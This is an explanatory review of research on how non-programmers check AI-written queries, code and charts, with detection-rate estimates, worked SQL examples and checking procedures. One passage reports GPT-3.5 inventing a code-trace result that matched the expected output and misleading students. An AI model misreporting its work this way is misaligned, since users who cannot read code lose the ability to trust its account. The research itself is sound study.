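Few studies plant errors in AI output and count how many of them non-programmers find. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) say it is an open question how people without SQL training verify a query. Their 20 participants could read SQL. The ten who used an AI query tool built on GPT-4o, an older model, answered 46% of their tasks correctly, compared with 64% for the ten who wrote queries by hand. With so few participants, the gap may be due to chance. But the group using the AI tool still got wrong answers even though they could read the queries, and most of those answers came with no visible sign of failure.

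The closest thing to a larger test is an experiment by Law, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Ninety people whose work involved data analysis, many with little or no coding experience, rated ten statements about visits to an online shop on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four were wrong. One was supposed to describe how shoppers aged 45 to 70 reached the site, but the AI system had not excluded shoppers of other ages.

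People who saw only the statements gave the wrong ones an average rating of +1.63 and the correct ones +1.11, so they could not reliably tell them apart. Those who also saw the code and its output rated the wrong statements at +0.03, which is neutral. Another group saw the steps of the calculation with the mistake highlighted in red, and rated the wrong statements at −2.17. This last figure measures whether people believe an accurate warning, because the researchers had already located the errors for them. The study reports average ratings, not how many people rejected each statement, so it does not give a detection rate.

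In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether answers that an AI agent had found by searching the web were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The task did not depend on reading code, and participants could check an answer by redoing the search in a browser, whereas a marketing manager cannot redo a statistical model. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with a standard record of the agent's actions, and the same proportion with a display designed to make errors easier to find. They wrongly rejected two of 24 correct answers with the standard record and none with the new display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the standard record (3.6).

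Programmers do no better on some tasks. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, lines stating a condition that a program should always satisfy. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases.

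*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing people who can barely read code. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent that sometimes delivered a program with a hidden defect. The program passed the checks provided, but the instructions made clear that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of theirs, and the six beginners fixed 17%, or about two of twelve. These figures count only the defects participants fixed, so the beginners may have noticed somewhat more.

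Effort alone did not determine whether participants succeeded. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases the extra work was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program for a club's accounts ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Tests with ordinary charges would all have passed, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should be zero. In another five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix.

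All of these people knew they were supposed to judge something, but non-programmers left to themselves may hardly check at all. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT over 60 sessions. They recorded only three attempts to verify the data or calculations behind a chart, although several participants said in interviews that they did not fully trust the system. Two participants charted film budgets and revenues over time and got opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one and added them up for the other without telling either of them.

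### A cautious range

The table gives estimated detection rates for a non-programmer who knows the subject, reads an accurate explanation and is looking for errors.

| Type of error | Estimated detection rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Method error that plainly conflicts with the request | 40–90% | Measured by Virk and Liu, on the pricing flaw alone |
| Other method errors that the explanation reveals | 10–50% | Lower end measured by Virk and Liu; upper end inferred from spreadsheets |
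| Omission | 0–40% | Measured by Virk and Liu on a few flaws; spreadsheet research also suggests a low rate |
| Intent error | 20–60% | Inferred; upper end from the average for spreadsheets, lower end a guess |
| Coding error that shows in neither the explanation nor the result | About 0% | Inferred; Virk and Liu excluded these errors |

The upper estimate of the detection rate for method errors is 48%, the share of planning errors that business students found in other students' spreadsheets. Those students could see the formulas, and non-programmers reading an explanation are unlikely to do better. The rate for intent errors is the hardest to estimate. The person knows what she meant, which should help, but an explanation often repeats the words of her request whether or not the program carries it out.

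For a mixture of errors, 10% to 50% seems a reasonable estimate of the share that non-programmers find. That could be too low for people working with their own company's figures, because they would have expectations about the results that Virk and Liu's participants lacked. Virk and Liu's list of flaws also includes minor ones that a manager might reasonably ignore. But in everyday use, nobody warns people to look for errors or pays them to do it, nobody corrects the explanation first, and some of the errors are in the code. The share found is therefore more likely to be near the bottom of the range than the top.

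### What review leaves behind

Three rates determine how many errors remain after review. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

and the share of her flags that are justified is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. The 40% detection rate is towards the favourable end of the range, and the false-alarm rate is an assumption. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and she catches 40 and misses 60. Of the 900 correct outputs, she flags 90 and accepts 810. She therefore accepts 870 outputs, of which 60 (6.9%) are wrong, and flags 130, of which 40 (31%) are wrong.

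Now suppose that a better AI system gets only 2% of outputs wrong and that she reviews exactly as well as before.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 12 |
| Good outputs flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Accepted outputs that are wrong | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Flags that are justified | 31% | 7.5% |

In both cases, review lowers the error rate among the outputs she uses by only about a third. Most of the improvement from 6.9% to 1.3% comes from the better AI system.

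The result depends heavily on both how many errors the reviewer catches and how many good outputs she flags. If she caught only 10% of errors and still flagged 10% of good outputs, the outputs she accepted would be wrong as often as the ones she started with, because she would be rejecting good and bad outputs at the same rate. If she caught 40% of errors but flagged 26% of good outputs, the false-alarm rate of Kaufman and Murali's programmers, only 15% of her flags would be correct with the weaker AI system and 3% with the better one.

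The calculation also assumes that a flagged output does no harm, but a user who flags one and asks the AI system to try again may get another wrong answer.

### Why better AI makes checking less rewarding

The reviewer finds one error in every 25 outputs she checks from the weaker system, and one in every 125 from the better one. If each check takes five minutes, the time needed to catch an error rises from about two hours to more than ten, plus the time she spends following up false alarms. It would be sensible to stop checking a chart for an internal newsletter at that rate. It might not be sensible to stop checking a payroll calculation, even though the work feels just as fruitless.

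The reviewer also learns from experience to doubt her suspicions. A suspicion is worth following up when 31% of flags are justified, but when only 7.5% are, she is wrong about 12 times in 13. She may respond by flagging less, which avoids some false alarms but means she catches fewer errors.

Research on human attention suggests that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which draws on this research to study language models, people monitoring for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and as the monitoring goes on. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on dividing decisions between people and AI, cites experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images often missed rare items. Newly trained airport security screeners did too. Looking for a knife in an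 X-ray image differs from judging an analysis, so the effect may not be the same size.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested people on AI-written programs with hidden defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but they fixed only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could easily be smaller. Still, the result fits what regular AI users said in the researchers' earlier interviews. One described checking the system's work at first, but added, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

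Users may still miss errors when an AI system explains its work. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, gave 16 Excel users an agent that paused to explain each step. They noticed slightly more problems per session than with an ordinary agent (2.1 versus 1.8), but they also trusted it more, and one said this made thorough checking feel less necessary.

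The kinds of error are also likely to change. Yan and colleagues found that developers and automatic checks remove crashes and absurd results more easily than plausible wrong answers, so the errors in the remaining 2% of outputs would be harder to spot than those in the original 10%. If the reviewer's detection rate fell from 40% to 20% as a result, she would catch 4 errors in 1,000 outputs and raise 98 false alarms. Of the outputs she accepted, 1.8% would be wrong, compared with 2% if she had not checked.

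## Reading an explanation of what the program does

For someone who cannot read code, the explanation that comes with a result is usually the easiest thing to check. She has to compare what the program does with what she wanted, which is hard to do from memory because a fluent explanation easily fills in whatever she had left vague.

### Writing down the request first

It therefore helps to write down what a correct answer would contain before looking at the AI system's answer. For the pet question, the note might read: "One line for each student who has at least one cat and at least one dog. Two students with the same first name get two lines. Pets that have died don't count." The original request specified only that the students have both a cat and a dog.

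The case for such a note is indirect. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, examined about 200 errors in code by Claude Opus 4.7 and a similar number in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the errors would have been visible in a plain-language description of the code. Of these, 44% to 47% arose because the request left a detail unspecified and the model made a plausible choice. For instance, the model might drop records the user expected to keep, or return a default value where the user would have wanted an error message.

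People also tend to rely too heavily on the first answer they see. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a set of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, recommends testing designs in which people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A non-programmer usually can't work out the answer, but she can commit to a description of it first.

She won't think of every ambiguous case in advance. When she finds a choice in the explanation that her note doesn't cover, she can decide what she wants and add it to the note.

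### One wrong query, explained in several ways

The wrong query in the pet example compares first names instead of students. The table shows how different kinds of explanation might describe that query. The wording is invented, but every description is true.

| Form | Explanation of the wrong query |
|---|---|
| Paragraph | The query finds the first names that occur among both the cat owners and the dog owners. |
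| Numbered steps | 1. List the first names of students with a cat. 2. List the first names of students with a dog. 3. Keep the first names that are on both lists. |
| Editable steps | The same steps, in boxes where the reader can correct the English and have the tool change the query to match. |
| Diagram | Two copies of the student table, each linked to the pet table, one marked "cat" and the other "dog", with both leading to "first_name". |
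| Restricted English | cat_names = first_name of each student whose id matches an owner_id where kind = 'cat'. dog_names = the same where kind = 'dog'. Return each value that is in both cat_names and dog_names. |

A reader who wants students with both animals will probably take the paragraph as confirmation that she will get them. The numbered steps put the faulty decision on its own line, which may make it easier to notice, as seemed to happen with the pricing flaw in Virk and Liu's second survey. But she could read step 3 carefully and still approve it if it doesn't occur to her that two students might share a name.

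This wording would expose the error: "Keep a first name if a cat owner and a dog owner both have it, even if they are two different students." The last clause describes a consequence of the code, so a line-by-line translation need not include it. She could uncover this consequence by asking a specific question, such as whether the list could include someone who has only a cat. Her note about students with the same name would suggest the question.

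Seeing the right query explained in the same style would help too. Its steps would list the *student numbers* of cat owners and of dog owners, then keep the numbers on both lists. A reader comparing the two explanations would more easily notice that the wrong query uses first names.

### Four ways to repair a query

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared some of these forms directly. Its 26 participants, recruited at a university, were nine SQL novices, ten people with intermediate knowledge and seven experienced users. Each spent 45 minutes repairing wrong queries that AI models had written for questions from Spider.

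For some queries, participants had only the SQL and its result and edited the code by hand. For others they also had one of three tools. The first, DIY, explained the query in steps, showed what each step returned, and offered drop-down menus for replacing parts of the query. The second drew the query as a diagram. The third, MISP, was a chatbot that asked about possible errors and rewrote the query.

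| Help available | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing only | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step explanations | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Even with the tools, people repaired only 29% to 36% of the hard queries, compared with 21% by direct editing, and these differences could also be due to chance.

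Every query in the experiment was wrong, so the results measure how well participants repaired queries, not how well they could tell wrong queries from correct ones. Their comments suggest that the explanations helped them find faults without helping them fix them. Most said the step explanations were good for identifying the incorrect part, but half said they were not useful for repairing it. Participants could use the menus to replace a column name, but not to add, remove or rearrange parts of a query. The tool also did not help them check a repair, and one participant said, "I did not trust my own edits".

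The design may also have hidden some benefit for novices. If participants ignored the tool they were given, Ning and colleagues counted the task as direct editing. Experienced users ignored the step explanations about half the time, while novices used them for 86% of the queries where they were available. The direct-editing results therefore include extra tasks done by the people who knew SQL best. With roughly 140 tasks for each kind of help, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

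Half of the 26 participants ranked the step explanations as most useful, and 16 ranked the chatbot dialogue last. The chatbot often introduced new errors while fixing old ones, and it gave no explanation that would have let participants check its changes.

### Steps that the user can edit

Several of the same researchers then built STEPS, a tool that lets people correct a query by editing its explanation (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*). STEPS uses fixed rules to divide the query into parts, put them in the order the database runs them, and translate each part with set phrases, such as "Return" for `SELECT`. When the user edits a step, the tool makes simple replacements itself. For more complicated changes, a model rewrites only the part of the query that the step describes, so the correction is less likely to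 cause an error elsewhere.

In a study of STEPS, 24 people tried it and two other tools, DIY and MISP. Ten of them had never used SQL. Each person had ten minutes with each tool to work on up to eight tasks. On average they completed 5.7 tasks correctly with STEPS, 3.5 with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. People who had never used SQL did about as well as those who wrote it fluently.

This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the previous one because participants typed their own requests, received a query that might be wrong, and decided when they had finished. Of the queries they considered finished, 14% were wrong with STEPS, 32% with DIY and 43% with MISP.

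The paper also reports an accuracy of 97.9%, but that test involved no people. A script compared each query with the correct answer, found every error and supplied the right correction. The figure measures how well STEPS carries out corrections once someone has found all the errors, which is difficult for non-programmers.

The two experiments are compatible. DIY and MISP did no better than direct editing in the first experiment, and STEPS did better than both tools in the second. Since DIY also explained queries in steps, much of the gain probably came from letting people edit the steps freely. But other differences may have contributed. The researchers were testing their own tool against a version of DIY they had rebuilt, and participants watched a six-minute tutorial for STEPS but only a two-minute one for DIY. Nobody in the second experiment worked without a tool, so it doesn't show how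 much STEPS improves on direct editing.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, used editable steps in spreadsheets for a somewhat different purpose. Their tool translated the generated code back into instructions that would make the system do the same thing again, so that users would learn how to phrase requests. In one task, participants had to find out how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, but for some of them the program counted the games played in New Orleans. One participant saw from the steps that the program had selected rows by "Host City", which the number alone would not have shown her, and immediately redirected it to the "Winner" column.

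Half of the 24 participants had these steps, and the other half had general guidance on writing requests, such as breaking a task into parts. Everyone completed all three tasks, so the experiment could not show a difference in final accuracy. The group with steps took about 33 minutes and the other group 28, a difference that may be due to chance. Those with steps were better at recognising that an answer was partly right and building on it, while the others tended to start again or rephrase the whole request. Only three of the 24 had little or no programming experience, so this is weak evidence about non-programmers.

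### Turning the query back into a question

A shorter kind of explanation restates the finished query as a question, which the user compares with her own. In *INTELLIEXPLAIN* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024), a model wrote this question in a style similar to the original, so that differences in meaning would stand out. One request was for the number of left-handed winners who had played in a tennis championship. The restated question added "but their opponents were not left-handed", which was not in the original request.

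The researchers compared their system with plain GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on ten SQL tasks and ten Python tasks that GPT-3.5 had initially got wrong. For the Python tasks, their system briefly described the program's logic instead of restating the question. Ten students used each system. Of the 20, 18 had no database experience, though nearly all had taken an introductory Python course.

| Tasks completed correctly | Plain GPT-3.5 | IntelliExplain |
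|---|---|---|
| SQL | 10% | 22% |
| Python | 26% | 52% |

Success roughly doubled in both languages, but students still failed most of the SQL tasks. The SQL gain is also uncertain, because its reported p-value of 0.042 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Only the IntelliExplain group saw what the code returned when it ran. The Python tasks came with expected outputs, and seven of the ten students looked at the results before deciding whether to study the explanation, so seeing the results probably accounts for some of the Python gain. For SQL, the students reported relying almost entirely on the explanations.

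The researchers also checked the explanations. All ten initial restated questions described their SQL queries accurately, but only five revealed the error. In a further sample of 30 wrong queries, 29 restated questions were accurate, and about half of those revealed the error. For Python, all 30 descriptions were accurate, and two thirds revealed the error. So even a student who understood the restated question perfectly would have had no sign of the error in about half of the SQL cases.

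### Documentation in restricted English

Short explanations leave out details, including some errors. Yuan and colleagues instead translate the whole program into restricted English, whose fixed grammar gives each sentence only one possible structure. They call the method verifiable literate programming, after an older practice of writing programs as documents for people to read. The sentences mix ordinary words with names from the code, as in "volatility_index exceeds threshold by 10 percent".

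Two experienced programmers judged that 82% of DeepSeek's errors and 83% of Claude's would be recognisable in such documentation. Most of these could be judged from the faulty line and a few lines around it. The remaining errors involved details of Python, such as what a library function does with a particular setting. These percentages are an upper limit for non-programmers, because the judges knew that each program was wrong and could see the failed tests.

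Few people would read a whole program in this form, so an AI model compares the documentation with the request, highlights suspicious lines and asks the user about them. With GPT-5.4, the tool asked roughly nine questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task. About 55% to 66% of its questions led to a change in the code.

The main results again come from simulated users. Across two models and two sets of tasks, the share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%. But the simulated user was a language model that could consult the correct program when answering questions. A test with real people had only eight participants, half of them with little programming experience, and each used the method on two of the eight tasks. Their success rate fell between the simulated results for the two models, and they rated the method highest for finding problems and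 understanding the code. This shows that the method can work for some users, but eight people are too few to show how often it would work for non-programmers.

### Whether the explanation matches the code

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the code does. A language model may instead describe what the code was meant to do, particularly if it has just written the code and still has the request in its context. For the wrong pet query, it might repeat the request, and the user would find nothing that conflicts with her note.

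Some of the students who used plain GPT-3.5 ran into this problem. When they asked it to work through the code on an example, it sometimes made up a final result that matched the expected one, even though the code would have returned something else. This misled many of them, and they failed the task.

Yet GPT-3.5 also wrote the restated questions in IntelliExplain, with the original request in view, and only one in 30 was inconsistent with the query. In that sample, unfaithful explanations were much rarer than faithful ones that failed to reveal the error. The model had worked examples to follow, so an ordinary chatbot may do worse. Asking for the explanation in a new conversation that contains the code but not the request prevents the model from copying the request's wording, though it can still make mistakes.

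An explanation produced by fixed rules cannot drift towards the request in this way, because the rules use only the code. It has other weaknesses:

- **Coverage.** Rules can translate only the kinds of code they were written for. The tool built by Liu and colleagues failed to produce an explanation 13 times in 159 queries.
- **Names.** The rules of Yuan and colleagues copy names from the code. If a program calls a list `active_customers` but the list includes closed accounts, the English version will repeat the misleading name.
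- **Library functions.** Their tool has a language model describe calls to ready-made functions, since a literal translation would be unreadable. They did not test separately how faithful the resulting documentation was.
- **Readability.** The closer the wording stays to the code, the more the reader needs to know about programming. Python counts from zero, for example, so "the item in position 1" is the second item. Liu and colleagues had to adjust such numbers before showing them to users.

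Editable steps have a further problem, because the same words must both explain the code to a person and instruct the system. "String" is a reliable instruction for a piece of text but means little to most spreadsheet users, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with "text" after checking that the new word still worked as an instruction. When they fed unedited steps back into the system, the new program gave the same output about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, a user who approved the steps and ran them again would have got a different result.

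### When explanations make people accept wrong answers

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, more than 1,500 online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). An AI system, about as accurate as the workers, suggested an answer and showed its confidence. Some workers also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the suggested answer.

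Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI system's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose when the system was right and fell when it was wrong, with no significant improvement overall. The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the suggested answer raised accuracy by about 5% on the cases the system got wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes unaided, and may have learned to trust the system less. A non-programmer is less likely to learn this from silent errors in code.

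Later experiments give conflicting results about how general the problem is. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and many of those answers were wrong. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found conditions in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even without a feature that forced them to think.

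*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit from explanations on LSAT questions, where explanations had done harm in 2020. With explanations from a language model, people corrected 47.5% of the AI system's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. They also accepted 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5%.

The difference may come from who wrote the explanations. In the 2020 experiment, a researcher wrote a short, plausible argument for whichever option the AI system had chosen, right or wrong. A model's own, longer explanation of a wrong answer may reveal the faulty step. Even in the favourable experiment, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers, although they could read the whole question for themselves, whereas someone who can't read code can't read the program they are checking.

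Showing people both sides seems more promising. The false-trust experiment had its best result when people saw an answer's merits and weaknesses together. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments for both possible answers did better on questions where the model's own guess was wrong, though this finding was exploratory. A user can get the opposing case by asking for the strongest reasons to think that a query does not answer her question. However, the lists of alternatives in Virk and Liu's survey had mixed effects, so giving people more to read does not always help.

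People also depend less on the explanation when they can check what it is based on. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. They often used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

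For a database query, the equivalent evidence is the data. In the pet example, a user who opened the lists of cat owners and dog owners with their last names would see Alice Smith on one and Alice Jones on the other.

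## Looking at the result before using it

A non-programmer can spot the error in the pet query from the lists of cat owners and dog owners because data is easier for her to judge than code. A preview is anything she sees of a program's result, or of the steps towards it, before she uses the result or lets the program change anything.

### What a preview can show

The simplest preview is the finished table. Someone who knows the subject may notice a negative age, or 25 rows where she wanted five. Long tables are harder to judge. *SQLucid* (2024), a paper about a tool for explaining database queries, cites earlier research which found that when a query returns a lot of data, users can reason about its steps more easily than about the rows.

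A chart makes a spike or a gap obvious but doesn't show the individual figures. It also doesn't show whether the program averaged them or added them up. In Lee and colleagues' study, two film charts showed opposite trends because one used averages and the other used totals.

Intermediate columns show how a program reached its result. If a payroll program displays hours, hourly rate and deductions next to each person's final pay, the reader can see which step went wrong. For a program that edits or deletes data, the most useful preview is a list of the records it is about to change.

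All of these views depend on the current data. The cat-and-dog query may give the right result today and the wrong one next month, so a preview cannot replace a test on made-up inputs. A preview of a web page also doesn't show who else can read the records behind it.

### A procedure for checking a result

A non-programmer can check most results in this order:

1. Before opening the result, write down roughly what it should contain: the number of rows, the columns, and a plausible range for the main figure. A sales report for a chain with 40 shops should have 40 rows.
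2. Compare a total with a trusted figure from somewhere else, such as the accounts or last month's report. A second figure from the same program may contain the same mistake.
3. Trace two or three cases by hand from the original records. At least one should be awkward, such as a customer with a refund or an employee who joined in the middle of the month.
4. Look for rows that should be there. Start from an independent list, such as the staff list, and look people up in the result.
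5. Accept the result only after finding the reason for any difference.

Nobody knows what share of errors the whole procedure catches, but researchers use parts of it. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) describes a test on five problems, including the wall bid, for which the researchers already had spreadsheets they trusted. They compared the outputs of Claude's spreadsheets with their own, then changed some inputs and compared again, which can reveal hard-coded numbers that the first comparison would miss. They also looked briefly at the formulas. All five of Claude's spreadsheets were correct, so spreadsheets for small, clearly worded problems may contain few errors for a reviewer to find. Most users have no trusted spreadsheet to compare with, though they may have one case already worked out.

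A query can leave out whole categories as well as single rows. One question in Spider is how many countries have a republic as their form of government. The experts' query counts only the countries whose entry is exactly "Republic", so it leaves out every "Federal Republic". The preview is a single number that looks reasonable. A list of each distinct entry in that column, with its number of countries, would reveal the missing countries.

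### Five singers and three rows

The Spider query that drops singers without concerts can pass nearly every check in the procedure. Suppose a concert promoter has five singers on her books:

| id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amara |
| 2 | Bruno |
| 3 | Chloe |
| 4 | Dev |
| 5 | Elena |

A second table records who sang at which concert:

| singer_id | concert |
|---|---|
| 1 | Spring Gala |
| 1 | Harbour Night |
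| 1 | Winter Ball |
| 2 | Spring Gala |
| 4 | Harbour Night |
| 4 | Winter Ball |

She asks for each singer's name and number of concerts, and the AI system writes this query:

```sql
SELECT singers.name, COUNT(*) AS concerts
FROM singers
JOIN performances ON performances.singer_id = singers.id
GROUP BY singers.id, singers.name;
```

The preview looks like this:

| name | concerts |
|---|---|
| Amara | 3 |
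| Bruno | 1 |
| Dev | 2 |

Every number in it is right. If the promoter traces Amara's concerts by hand, she finds three. The counts add up to six, the number of rows in the performances table. A bar chart would have three bars and no visible gap.

The promoter finds the error by counting the singers. She has five, but the result lists only three. `JOIN` keeps only the singers who appear in both tables, so it dropped Chloe and Elena, who have no performances. The total did not reveal the error because a singer with no concerts adds nothing to it, but the average comes out as two concerts per singer instead of 1.2. If she wanted to know who needs more work, the result would also be missing the two singers who need it most.

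With five singers she might notice this without counting. With 500 singers, 40 of whom have no concerts, she probably wouldn't.

Her next request, to include singers with no concerts, can introduce a new error. The usual repair is to replace `JOIN` with `LEFT JOIN`, which keeps every singer and adds a row with blanks for anyone without a performance. If the query still uses `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows, it counts each of those blank rows as a concert:

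| name | concerts |
|---|---|
| Amara | 3 |
| Bruno | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 |
| Dev | 2 |
| Elena | 1 |

Now all five singers are there, so the check that caught the first error finds nothing. But the counts add up to eight instead of six, and the comparison of totals, which was no use before, catches the second error. The correct query counts only real performances:

```sql
SELECT singers.name, COUNT(performances.singer_id) AS concerts
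FROM singers
LEFT JOIN performances ON performances.singer_id = singers.id
GROUP BY singers.id, singers.name;
```

After any repair, then, she needs to repeat all the checks, including those the earlier version passed.

### How people check in practice

People who work with data for a living tend to check less systematically than this. *Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 people who make charts and dashboards and asked how they verify what language models give them.

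| Check | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-checking a few data points | 5 |
| Checking summary statistics | 5 |
| Running the generated code | 4 |
| Comparing with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same or another AI model to check | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |
| Comparing with trusted outside sources | 2 |

The interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, so people may have left out checks they use or mentioned ones they rarely use. Still, the promoter's first query would probably pass all three of the most common checks. Nothing in the result looks wrong, and a spot check on any of the three singers passes. One interviewee checks "the min, the max, the middle" against the source data, but the promoter's source tables have no concert counts to compare against.

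Looking for visible errors catches some mistakes. One interviewee received a temperature map with the hot areas in blue and the cold areas in red. Another described subtler failures, where the code runs and the output looks fine at first, but the code has grouped the data incorrectly or used an unsuitable default setting. Chart tools often don't display the code, and some interviewees could not have read it anyway.

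A third interviewee's experience with a map shows why an edited result needs a fresh check. The AI system shaded the requested US states but left one out. When asked to add it, the system also shaded the whole eastern seaboard. On the next attempt, it cleared the seaboard but coloured in the Canadian provinces. These changes were obvious on a map, but similar changes scattered through a table of 5,000 rows would be much harder to see.

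People who can program also tend to judge results by eye. *GridBook* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues, 2022) describes a spreadsheet in which users write formulas in ordinary language. In lab studies, 20 data analysts could see their request, the generated formula and its result. They relied heavily on eyeballing the result, and rarely read the formulas or tested them rigorously. They also found the formulas hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language.

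### Helper columns and sample rows

A tool can make looking at results more systematic. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel add-in that helps people inspect an AI-generated column without seeing the code. In the paper's example, an analyst asks for a column of initials for 11 people. The first few rows are correct (Christopher Michael Fleming becomes CMF), but the program returns nothing for the two people who have no middle name.

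ColDeco offers two ways to find this out, besides a plain-language description of the calculation. It can split the new column into helper columns, one for each part of the calculation. The analyst sees that the first letters of the first and last names are correct and that the error appears where the program joins the first and middle initials. ColDeco also groups rows that the program treats the same way and shows one row from each group. Here, one group has nine rows with initials, and the other has two rows without.

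To form the groups, the tool records a few simple facts about each value, such as whether it is missing, blank or a positive number. Rows with the same pattern in every relevant column, including the hidden intermediate columns, go into the same group. This works well for blanks and special cases, but it may not separate a correct price from a wrong one, since both are positive numbers.

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 spreadsheet users, who had up to seven minutes for each of four generated columns. Two columns were correct, and two had a bug that affected a small set of rows. On the faulty columns, participants gave the right verdict in 20 of 48 attempts (42%), gave the wrong one in 12 and ran out of time in 16. They were right in 63% of the attempts they finished, which is close to the average for inspecting ordinary spreadsheets. On the correct columns they were right in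 43 of 48 attempts, but those tasks were simpler, and a participant could get them all right by accepting every column.

Every participant had the sample rows and descriptions throughout, but had helper columns for only two of the four tasks. The helper columns did not measurably help. In one task, a program was supposed to mark TV shows that were either very popular or highly rated by at least 10,000 voters. Two of the 12 people with helper columns diagnosed the bug correctly, compared with seven of the 12 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bug was in the last of a chain of conditions, and participants had to split the column four times to reach the values they needed. On the other faulty column, the two groups did about equally well.

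Participants nevertheless rated the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and one called them a "show-your-work button". As with the explanations in earlier experiments, how much people like a feature is weak evidence of how many errors it helps them find. Some participants struggled to understand how the tool had chosen its sample rows and went back to scanning the table.

The study does not establish how much ColDeco helps non-programmers. Eighteen of the 24 participants had at least moderate programming experience, and nobody worked without the tool for comparison. The prototype also handled only calculated columns in a single table. It would not have helped the promoter, whose query produces a new table with no row to inspect for two singers.

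### Previewing a plan

Some newer tools let the user preview an agent's plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a preview mode for Excel, which they describe in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. The agent asks questions about the request, then lists up to seven steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps, run only the first few and look at the workbook, or run them all.

Twenty-four people who were familiar with formulas each did one task with the planning mode and one without it. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only ten changed the first plan, and only six ran part of it to check progress. With planning, 14% of their requirements came up after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 41% without it. The finished workbooks were similar with and without planning.

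Planning thus brought out people's wishes earlier, which could help prevent intent errors. But the tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, had no single right answer, so the study could not measure whether people noticed mistakes. People made only modest use of partial execution, which suggests that many users will not inspect intermediate results just because there is a button for it.

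### Programs that change data

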